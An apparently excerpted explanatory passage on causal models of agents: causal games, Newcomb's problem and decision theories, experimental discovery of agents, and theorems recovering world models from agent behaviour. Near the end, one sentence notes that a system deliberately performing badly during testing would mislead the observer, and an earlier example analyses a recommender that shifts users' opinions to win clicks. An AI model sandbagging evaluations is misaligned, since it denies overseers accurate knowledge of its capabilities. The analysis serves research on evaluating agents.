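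*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) studies a job market with the same kind of loop. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm uses an automated hiring system whose only input is whether the worker has a degree. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

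There are three kinds of equilibrium.

- Nobody goes to university, and the firm hires people without degrees. It could treat graduates in any way, since there aren't any. The worker's average payoff is 5.
- Half the hard workers and none of the lazy ones go. The firm hires every graduate, and hires others with probability 4/5. The average payoff is 4.
- Everyone goes. The firm hires every graduate, and would hire others with probability at most 3/5. The average payoff is 3.5.

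Hammond and colleagues give every node an extra parent, called a mechanism variable, so that the diagram includes the dependence between policies. This variable holds the conditional probabilities of a chance or utility node, and for a decision it is the policy. An arrow runs into a policy from each mechanism that the player has to take into account. In the job market, each player has to take the other's policy into account, so arrows run in both directions between the two policies.

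The graph may have loops among the mechanisms but not among the original variables. A loop can have several solutions, each of which is an equilibrium of the game. A question about the game therefore has a set of answers unless we know which equilibrium the players are in.

Which arrows we need also depends on what we assume about the players. A policy can be a best response even if it makes a bad choice in a situation that never arises. If there were no lazy workers, for example, a best response could include any rule for lazy workers. The proportion of lazy workers therefore affects which policies are best responses, but it doesn't matter if we require sensible choices in every situation, as strategic relevance does.

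### Interventions that players do and don't know about

A causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram whose arrows are causal. A structural causal game is a causal game in which all the randomness is in background variables, which makes it possible to answer counterfactual questions. In both, an intervention can take place before or after the players choose their policies.

A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable after the players have fixed their policies, so they cannot adapt to it. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, and the players know about it when they choose their policies. Suppose the government sends every worker to university, or allocates places by a lottery that gives each worker a 1/2 chance. These are the worker's average payoffs.

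| Equilibrium before the change | No intervention | Everyone sent to university | Places by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes, firm unaware of the change | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 1.75 to 4.25 |
| Half the hard workers go, firm unaware | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Everyone goes, firm unaware | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 to 3.25 |
| Any of these, firm aware | – | 3.5 | 4.25 |

When the firm knows about the lottery, it knows a degree carries no information about the worker. Its best choice is then to hire everyone, which gives the worker an average payoff of 5 minus an average university cost of 0.75. When the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it keeps treating degrees as it did before. For example, if everyone used to go to university, the firm may reject everyone who loses the lottery because it wrongly treats their lack of a degree as informative.

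Setting a policy also differs from observing one. There is no equilibrium in which the worker chooses by lottery regardless of whether they are hard-working or lazy, so someone who assumed best responses could never observe that policy. But we can still impose it and work out how the firm would respond.

In the equilibrium where half the hard workers go to university, the three levels of causal question have different answers. The workers we observe at university are all hard-working and have an average payoff of 4. If we send a random worker without the firm's knowledge, the average is 3.5. Workers who stayed away would have averaged 3.33 if they had gone, because two-thirds of them are lazy.

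Counterfactuals about a randomised choice need a further assumption. Infinitely many deterministic rules, combined with background noise, produce the same probabilities for a player's choice, but they can imply different answers about what the player would have done in another situation. Hammond and colleagues assume that the randomness is independent between situations and between policies, unless the modeller knows more about how the player randomises.

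Some players may know about a change while others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to cases where agents respond to any subset of the interventions. In the equilibrium just described, suppose the government pays 1.5 to anyone who goes to university, and only workers know about the payment. Lazy workers would then get 4.5 by going and 4 by not going, so they would go too, and the firm would hire them because it believes every graduate is hard-working.

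In 2026, Benthall and Lujan proposed structural causal decision processes, which build on structural causal games but so far cover only one agent. They plan to extend the framework to several agents and add methods for learning equilibria, and they are developing scikit-agent, an open-source package for models of this kind.

### Newcomb's problem

The firm responds to the worker's policy because it wants to hire well. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a predictor responds to an agent's policy by forecasting what the agent will do. A clear box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time and fills the boxes before the agent chooses.

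Let Π be the agent's policy, D its act, P the prediction, B the contents of the opaque box and U the money the agent receives. If the predictor works by examining the policy, the arrows are Π → D, Π → P, P → B, B → U and D → U. Proponents of the main decision theories can all accept this diagram, but they use it differently.

Evidential decision theory conditions on the act and cuts no arrows. The path D ← Π → P → B is open, so taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

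Causal decision theory intervenes on the act, which cuts Π → D, so the act has no connection with the contents of the box. If the agent thinks the million is there with probability p, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000p and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

Another approach is to intervene on the policy. This cuts any arrows into Π but keeps Π → D and Π → P, so the prediction changes along with the act. One box is again worth $990,000 and two boxes $11,000. In the terms of causal games, this approach treats the choice as a pre-policy intervention that the predictor can respond to, whereas causal decision theory treats it as a post-policy intervention that the predictor doesn't know about.

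*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be running in several places, including the predictor's model of the agent. We can draw the function as a node F with arrows to the agent's policy and to anything else that computes F. The agent asks which output of F would have the best results.

Changing what the predictor examines separates the four approaches.

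| What the predictor examined | Condition on the act | Intervene on the act | Intervene on the policy | Intervene on the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own policy | one box | two boxes | one box | one box |
| A copy that runs the same function | one box | two boxes | two boxes | one box |
| A gene that influences which function a person runs | one box | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes |

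If the prediction comes from a copy of the agent, the diagram contains F → Π and F → P but no arrow from Π to P, so changing the original agent's policy does not change the prediction. If the prediction is based on a gene, it depends on something upstream of F, and only conditioning on the act still makes taking one box look better.

Some defenders of evidential decision theory reply that an agent usually knows its own inclinations, and that once it knows its policy, its act provides no further evidence about the gene. But knowing the policy also blocks the path D ← Π → P in the original problem, so the same reply gives an evidential agent a reason to take two boxes there.

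Causal decision theorists reply to the other approaches that the money is already in the box or it isn't. An agent can't now choose the prediction or the policy it had when the predictor examined it. People who take one box do end up richer, but David Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational choices. Causal decision theorists agree that an agent would be wise to commit to one box before the prediction if it can, because changing its policy then causes the prediction to change. An agent that expects to take two boxes should pay up to $979,000 to bind itself in this way.

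Yudkowsky and Soares think that if an agent would pay to commit itself in advance, its decision theory serves it badly. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes one box without having to commit itself first. They hold that the choice and the prediction are linked because both depend on the same computation, so cutting that link leaves out a real feature of the problem.

The link is hard to specify. Intervening on F means supposing that a fixed function has a different output than it actually has, which is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a general method for working out what else would be different. It also isn't always clear when two systems compute the same function. For example, a predictor that used only statistics about similar people could be 99% accurate without running anything like the agent's reasoning.

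*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses mechanism variables to classify decision theories by which node they use and whether they condition or intervene on it. This makes the disagreement between the theories precise, but doesn't settle which one a rational agent should follow.

### Finding decisions and utilities by experiment

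The methods so far require someone to label the decisions and utilities in advance. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues instead start with unlabelled variables and find the labels by experiment. They define an agent roughly as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

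In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and its decision D is to go left or right. The ground is icy, so its final position X matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The diagram is D → X → U.

Each variable has a mechanism: the mouse's rule for D, the slipperiness of the ice for X, and the usual place of the cheese for U. The mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. A change to a mechanism applies in every round, so the mouse can adapt to it, whereas a change to an ordinary variable applies in a single round after the mouse has finished learning.

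The algorithm first looks for arrows between mechanisms. To test for an arrow from one mechanism to another, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies the first and sees whether the second changes. The table gives the chance of cheese for each choice in some of these experiments.

| Conditions | Go right | Go left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Cheese on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
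| Position matches the choice with probability 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Position random, cheese usually on the right | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| Position random, cheese usually on the left | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |

Moving the cheese or changing the ice changes the mouse's rule, so the mechanisms of both U and X have arrows into the rule. We still need to find out which of these two variables matters to the mouse for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V terminal if it passes two tests.

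1. V's mechanism still responds to W's after the experimenter stops W from affecting anything else.
2. V's mechanism stops responding once V itself has no effect on anything.

The arrow from the cheese's mechanism passes both tests. Test 1 has nothing to cut off, because no variable comes after U. For test 2, the experimenter makes the mouse's position random, regardless of what the mouse chooses. The last two rows of the table show that the mouse then has no reason to change its rule when the cheese is moved.

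The arrow from the ice's mechanism fails test 1. The mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese, so if it gets cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up, it no longer matters how slippery the ice is.

The algorithm then labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. D is therefore a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable. The algorithm assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows link them.

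### What the guarantee assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions.

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- Agents choose optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order. Without this, a mouse that switched sides for no reason in the last two rows of the table would seem to be responding to the cheese.
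- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows into them.
- The experimenter can make each variable any deterministic function of its parents.

With weaker assumptions, the algorithm still finds a decision as long as the model includes a variable that the agent uses the decision to influence, and the agent can adapt to the experiments. But it may also label other variables as decisions.

The first assumption excludes some important cases, such as assistance games, in which a robot tries to help a person whose preferences it can't observe. Because the robot and the person have the same utility, the algorithm treats them as one agent.

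In another case, Alice's choice affects only Bob's utility, while Bob's choice affects both their utilities. The algorithm identifies Bob's decision but wrongly labels Alice's decision and utility as chance variables, because her choice has no effect on her own utility once Bob's policy is fixed. She might still benefit from a policy of rewarding Bob if he could see that policy and respond to it. This resembles Newcomb's problem, where the agent's policy affects the payout through the prediction. The assumptions about optimal play rule out agents that use such influence. Kenton and colleagues leave open which real agents learn to use it.

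The method can also correct an existing diagram. In actor–critic learning, a critic estimates the reward for each action, and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A modeller might treat only the critic as an agent, with accurate estimates as its goal. The single-agent test then shows no incentive to control the state of the world, although the whole system controls that state to get reward. The algorithm finds two agents, so the single-agent test doesn't apply. If the modeller merges them into one agent that chooses actions for reward, the test shows the incentive.

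*Discovering Agents* also gives a general condition for trusting the incentive tests: the mechanisms of chance and utility variables don't respond to other mechanisms. The recommender's click predictor breaks this condition if the developers fit it to past data.

Many methods that infer causes from data assume that mechanisms are independent of one another, so arrows between mechanisms also cause problems for these methods. That assumption is reasonable for the effect of altitude on temperature, which is the same in every country, but it fails for an agent's decision rule, which changes whenever the agent learns that a relevant part of its environment works differently.

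### Choosing the variables

The labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint, a factory uses it to make a thermometer, and the thermometer may or may not give correct readings. With all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness instead. Each label makes sense for the variables included. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, a later version of the abstract by Kenton et al., adds that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

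The modeller also has to decide which variables are mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism, and that the choice can determine the result. For example, if the modeller drew the mouse's rule, the ice and the usual place of the cheese as ordinary variables with ordinary arrows between them, the causal model would be essentially the same, but the algorithm would no longer find an agent. The paper avoids the problem by using ordinary causal diagrams, which have no separate mechanism variables.

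Readers of the online summary raised related concerns. Ryan Carey commented that the idea behind *Discovering Agents* works well when the variables divide neatly into ordinary ones and mechanisms. Another commenter argued that the paper doesn't apply this division consistently, since the recommender's model of a user describes how the user's preferences work but appears as an ordinary variable.

The division is easiest to defend when a system learns over many rounds, as the mouse does. Whatever stays the same from round to round is then a mechanism, and everything else is an ordinary variable.

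### Applying the method to a trained model

A trained policy that no longer learns won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count most trained reinforcement learning policies as agents. The training process does count, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Similarly, a thermostat won't adjust if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring.

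To test a trained model this way, developers have to change its environment and retrain it. For the recommender with tailored posts, they could do this with simulated users, as follows.

1. Retrain the system on users whose opinions never change. Partisan posts then get fewer clicks than neutral ones, so a well-trained system switches to neutral posts. Its policy responds to how posts affect opinions.
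2. Make clicks random, and vary the effect of posts on opinions again. If the policy no longer responds, the system was changing opinions only as a means to clicks.
3. Stop posts from affecting either opinions or clicks, and vary the click rate. If the policy doesn't respond now, but did when posts had their usual effects, then the choice of posts is a decision and clicks are the utility.

The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of mechanisms. With ten mechanisms and only two settings for each, checking every possible arrow into one policy by brute force takes 2⁹ = 512 runs. More efficient search methods exist, but each setting needs several runs because training can produce different policies in the same environment, and developers could otherwise mistake random variation for a response. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes the algorithm as theoretical, not practical.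 That seems right for large models, although the algorithm is feasible for small simulations.

A language model might be easier to test, because it can sometimes adapt to a written description without retraining. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to classify as agents because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. The experimenter could similarly change both the environment and the description given to the model, then see whether the model acts differently. If it adapted for the right reasons, the deployed model would itself meet the definition. A lack of response would be harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the description or not believed it.

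## Inferring an agent's causal model from its behaviour

Kenton and colleagues change an agent's environment to find out what the agent is trying to achieve. Similar experiments can show what the agent knows about that environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent keeps making good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can work out an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's choices alone.

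### The robust-agents theorem

Regret is the expected utility an agent loses by not following the best policy. If the best policy earns 0.80 on average and the agent earns 0.75, its regret is 0.05.

A distributional shift is a change in the environment's probabilities, for example between training and use. Richens and Everitt consider shifts caused by interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or flipping it. A mixture applies each of several local interventions with a given probability.

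Suppose an agent's regret is at most δ after every mixture of local interventions. The theorem states that, under four main assumptions, the agent's policies for these mixtures determine an approximate causal diagram of all the variables that affect the utility, together with their probabilities. The errors are zero when δ is zero, and grow in proportion to δ when it is small.

- The observer knows the utility function and which variables make up the environment, including every common cause. The agent doesn't have to observe them all.
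- The agent knows which shift has occurred when it decides.
- The decision doesn't change anything else that affects the utility. Guessing the weather meets this condition, but recommending posts that change a user's opinions doesn't.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment. Otherwise the agent could ignore the shifts.

The theorem holds for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average. Such a variable would never affect the best choice, so the agent's behaviour couldn't reveal it.

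### Finding where the choice flips

An agent guesses whether a lamp is on (X = 1) or off (X = 0), and earns 1 for a correct guess. The lamp is on with probability p, which the observer doesn't know. With probability q, someone unplugs the lamp, which forces X to 0. The agent knows q, but not whether anyone has unplugged the lamp this time.

1. Set q to 0 and note the agent's guess. If the guess is "off", use an intervention that forces the lamp on instead.
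2. Raise q until the guess changes.
3. At that point both guesses are equally good, so (1 − q)p = 1/2.
4. Solve for p. If the guess flips at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

A single guess of "on" shows only that p is at least 1/2. Varying q gives a value for p because the observer knows q and can compare p with it.

The same procedure can reveal causes. For example, if a timer runs half the time, the observer can repeat the procedure while forcing the timer on or off.

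| Timer | Guess flips at | Chance that the lamp is on |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | q = 0.375 | 0.8 |
| Forced on | q = 0.444 | 0.9 |
| Forced off | q = 0.286 | 0.7 |

The flip moves, so the timer affects the lamp. If the lamp controlled the timer instead, all three flips would be at 0.375. The observer can also work out the probability t that the timer runs without seeing the timer, because 0.9t + 0.7(1 − t) = 0.8 gives t = 0.5. In larger diagrams, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that enter the utility directly and work back through their causes, holding the other variables fixed.

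The example also shows why the agent needs causal knowledge. Suppose someone forces the timer off and sets q to 1/3. If the timer controls the lamp, the lamp is on with probability 0.7 × 2/3 = 0.47, and the agent should guess "off". If the lamp controls the timer, the probability is 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53, and it should guess "on". An agent that had only watched the lamp and timer couldn't tell these cases apart. Richens and Everitt conclude that no training method can produce a fully robust agent unless the training data or some further assumption distinguishes such cases.

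The converse of the theorem also holds. An accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any of these shifts, and for other utility functions over the same variables. An agent that becomes robust while pursuing one goal therefore gains information it could use to pursue many others.

### How regret blurs the estimate

Guessing "on" earns 2(1 − q)p − 1 more than guessing "off". An agent with regret of up to δ may make either guess whenever this difference is between −δ and δ. A flip at q therefore establishes only that

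(1 − δ) / (2(1 − q)) ≤ p ≤ (1 + δ) / (2(1 − q)).

If the agent's answer flips at 0.375, an allowance of δ = 0.05 puts p between 0.76 and 0.84, and an allowance of δ = 0.25 puts it between 0.6 and 1. The agent may also switch back and forth near the flip, so Richens and Everitt try many random values of q and use the proportion of each answer.

As δ grows, the procedure misses the weakest causal links first. With δ = 0.05, the lamp's probability is between 0.855 and 0.945 with the timer forced on, and between 0.665 and 0.735 with it forced off. These ranges don't overlap, so the timer must affect the lamp. Once δ reaches 0.125, the ranges meet and the procedure leaves out the arrow. The recovered diagram may therefore lack some true arrows, but it has no false ones.

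Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden binary variables, and recovered the underlying models from the agents' choices.

### Varying the goal instead of the environment

In a second theorem, the environment stays the same and the observer varies the agent's goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, where the agent always sees the current state. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

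A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

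Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 gives the same guarantee. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so a capable agent may know very little about rare accidents.

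The proof uses another switch in the agent's choice. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.8 each time a robot pushes it. The robot must push it ten times and can aim for the door to open either at most r times or more than r times. When r is 7, an optimal robot chooses "more than 7", which has a 68% chance. When r is 8, it chooses "at most 8", which has a 62% chance. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the probability of the door opening on each push is between 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 pushes, the range would be about 0.01 wide.

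Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot infer any limits on the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if the policy is optimal. For example, if one lever opens a door more often than another, the agent should pull the better lever whether the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.1.

An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents were trained on records of random behaviour, and longer records made them more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. In this small environment, good average performance was still enough for the procedure to work. Its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within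 4%.

Achieving many goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many shifts. If a lamp and a timer change in the same time step, the transition probabilities generally don't show which one controls the other. An agent can plan perfectly with those probabilities and still not know what would happen if someone tampered with the timer.

### What it means to contain a model

Both theorems show that a policy contains certain information, but Richens and colleagues say that theirs doesn't show whether the agent uses it to plan. A printed table of the best guess for every value of q would pass the lamp test, because 0.8 can be calculated from the point where its entries change.

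This result bears on Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues reply that a general agent can't avoid learning how its environment works, which removes a main reason for trying to build one without a world model. This is a good reply to engineers who hope to get by with less knowledge, but it doesn't show that the agent must have a separate component that represents the world, which was closer to Brooks's concern.

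The theorems improve on two older results. Both papers argue that the "good regulator" theorem of 1970 shows only that some best controller responds to each state in a fixed way, and the response could be the same in every state. The theorem had supposedly shown that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Savage's theorem of 1954 assigns beliefs and a utility function to anyone whose preferences are consistent enough, but those beliefs may be false. The new theorems require the agent to succeed in the real environment, so the model they recover is true of that environment.

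Behavioural methods can miss what an agent believes, because an agent that knows a great deal but plans badly will reveal less than it knows. Researchers who can read the agent's internal activations may find this knowledge directly, but behavioural methods still work when a developer keeps the agent's weights private.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) relies on a stronger reading of a 2025 proof, which it cites as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. The paper describes training a language model to simulate the environments that AI agents act in. If "necessary" means that general agents must contain the information in a world model, the theorem supports the claim in fully observed environments. But if they already contain that information, the theorem alone doesn't justify training a separate simulator. The reason to train one would have to be that it improves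 agents in practice.

### Predicting choices in a new setting

Developers often have records from only one environment and want to know what a system will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what developers can infer from such records. They assume that the system acts as if it chooses the best decision according to an internal causal model. They call the system grounded if this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. They also assume that the observer has unlimited data on those effects.

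In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximise recoveries. Z, a measure of blood pressure, is 1 in 40% of patients. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that sets Z to 1.

| Treatment | Share of all patients who have Z = 1 without the drug and recover | Possible recovery rate when the drug sets Z to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
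| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

The drug changes nothing for the 40% whose Z would have been 1 anyway, so the training results still apply to them. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond when Z is 1. Anywhere from none to all of them might recover, and the share can differ between treatments. The AI may therefore believe treatment 1's advantage is anything from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the training data exactly. The recovery rates with the drug are 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0 under one model, and 0.4 and 0.8 under the other. Two AIs, one with each model, would look the same in training but choose different treatments for the new patients.

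More records would make the estimates of 0.2 and 0.4 more precise, but even infinite data would not narrow the range, because the records don't show how the other 60% respond.

If the AI sees nothing else about the patient, an observer can be sure that it won't choose treatment d* when some other treatment d satisfies

P(Z = z, Y = 1 | do(d)) + P(Z = z, Y = 0 | do(d*)) > 1,

where Y = 1 means recovery and z is the value that the drug sets. This condition is exact: if no treatment d satisfies it, some model that fits the data makes d* at least as good as the alternatives. In the example, the sum for ruling out treatment 0 is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If 90% of patients already had Z = 1, and 90% of these recovered with treatment 1 but only 30% with treatment 0, the sum would be 0.81 + 0.63 = 1.44. The AI would then certainly avoid treatment 0. When the treatment doesn't affect Z, the sum can't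 exceed 1 unless more than half the patients already have the value that the drug sets.

The range changes with what the observer can assume.

| Assumption | Believed advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and the drug sets Z to 1 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| As above, but the AI's beliefs about training may be wrong by up to 0.1 for any event | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| As in the first row, but the AI pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
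| Z becomes 1 in 90% of patients for unknown reasons (range for patients with Z = 1) | −0.55 to 1 |
| The AI knows only that something about Z has changed | −1 to 1 |

Bellot and colleagues prove that the last row gives no information, whatever the training data are. If an AI reliably distinguishes two options only when they differ by more than λ, the 1 in the condition above becomes 1 + λ.

Causal assumptions can narrow the range. If the AI believed that Z and recovery had no common cause, it would expect the results for patients with Z = 1 to apply to everyone. Treatment 1 would then have a recovery rate of 0.4/0.4 = 1 and treatment 0 a rate of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the AI would choose treatment 1. But this prediction depends on the assumption holding in the AI's own model, which we can't confirm from the training records. Records from other environments also narrow the range by ruling out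 some of the models that fit the training records.

The same approach shows that behaviour alone can never establish that an AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are nearly fair. Suppose an observer wants to know whether the AI believes that changing a person's gender would change how well its decision turns out. Given the AI's behaviour, the believed difference could always lie anywhere in a range of width 1 that includes zero.

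### Why the results don't conflict

The robust-agents theorem shows that an agent's causal model can be recovered from its behaviour, while Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour may not determine even the agent's next choice. The results differ because they assume the observer has seen different behaviour.

| Result | What the observer sees | What the agent must do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
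| Richens and Everitt | choices after every mixture of local interventions | have low regret each time | an approximate causal model of what affects the utility |
| Richens and colleagues | choices for many long goals in one environment | come close enough to the best success rate | approximate transition probabilities |
| Bellot and colleagues | the effects of every decision in one environment | predict those effects correctly and choose the best option by its own model | a range for what it believes elsewhere |

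To run the flip procedure on the medical AI, an observer would have to watch it choose under many mixtures of interventions, including the drug that sets Z to 1 for everyone. The observer would then already have seen the choice that Bellot and colleagues want to predict, so the robust-agents theorem is little help in predicting an untested choice. It is more useful for learning about the environment, or for working out what an agent with the same knowledge but a different goal could do.

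Evidence that a system is robust can partly replace these observations. If doctors knew the drug's true effects, and knew that the AI had low regret among patients who take it, they could predict the AI's choice whenever one treatment was clearly better. But they would need a reason to trust the AI's robustness that didn't come from the training environment alone.

### Applying the theorems to real systems

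Neither of the theorems for recovering a model applies to the recommender from earlier sections. Its posts change users' opinions, which then affect clicks, so it violates the robust-agents theorem's condition on decisions. Richens and Everitt expect this theorem to extend to such cases, because the condition mainly simplifies the proofs. The general-agents theorem allows actions to change the environment, but it requires the agent to observe the full state, and the recommender can't observe opinions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion still holds without full observation. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which cites both theorems, looks for related results about robust decisions under uncertainty.

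Another difficulty is that the agent is told about the shift. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so an agent that adapts without being told must have learned at least as much. But in the lamp example, no agent could adapt without knowing q. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who must make good decisions there without experimenting first.

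The observer must also know what the agent wants. Suppose the lamp is on half the time, and the agent values a correct "on" twice as much as a correct "off". Its guess flips when (1 − q)p = 1/3, which is at q = 1/3. An observer who assumed the agent valued both equally would conclude that p was 0.75 instead of 0.5. The flips would also mislead the observer if the system deliberately performed badly during the test.

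Scale is probably the greatest obstacle. The 20-state experiment had up to 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities to recover, and estimating each one takes many queries. An environment with just 50 binary variables has about 10¹⁵ states. Richens and colleagues hope that safety researchers will eventually extract world models from capable agents and use those models to check plans, and they list scalable methods as future work.
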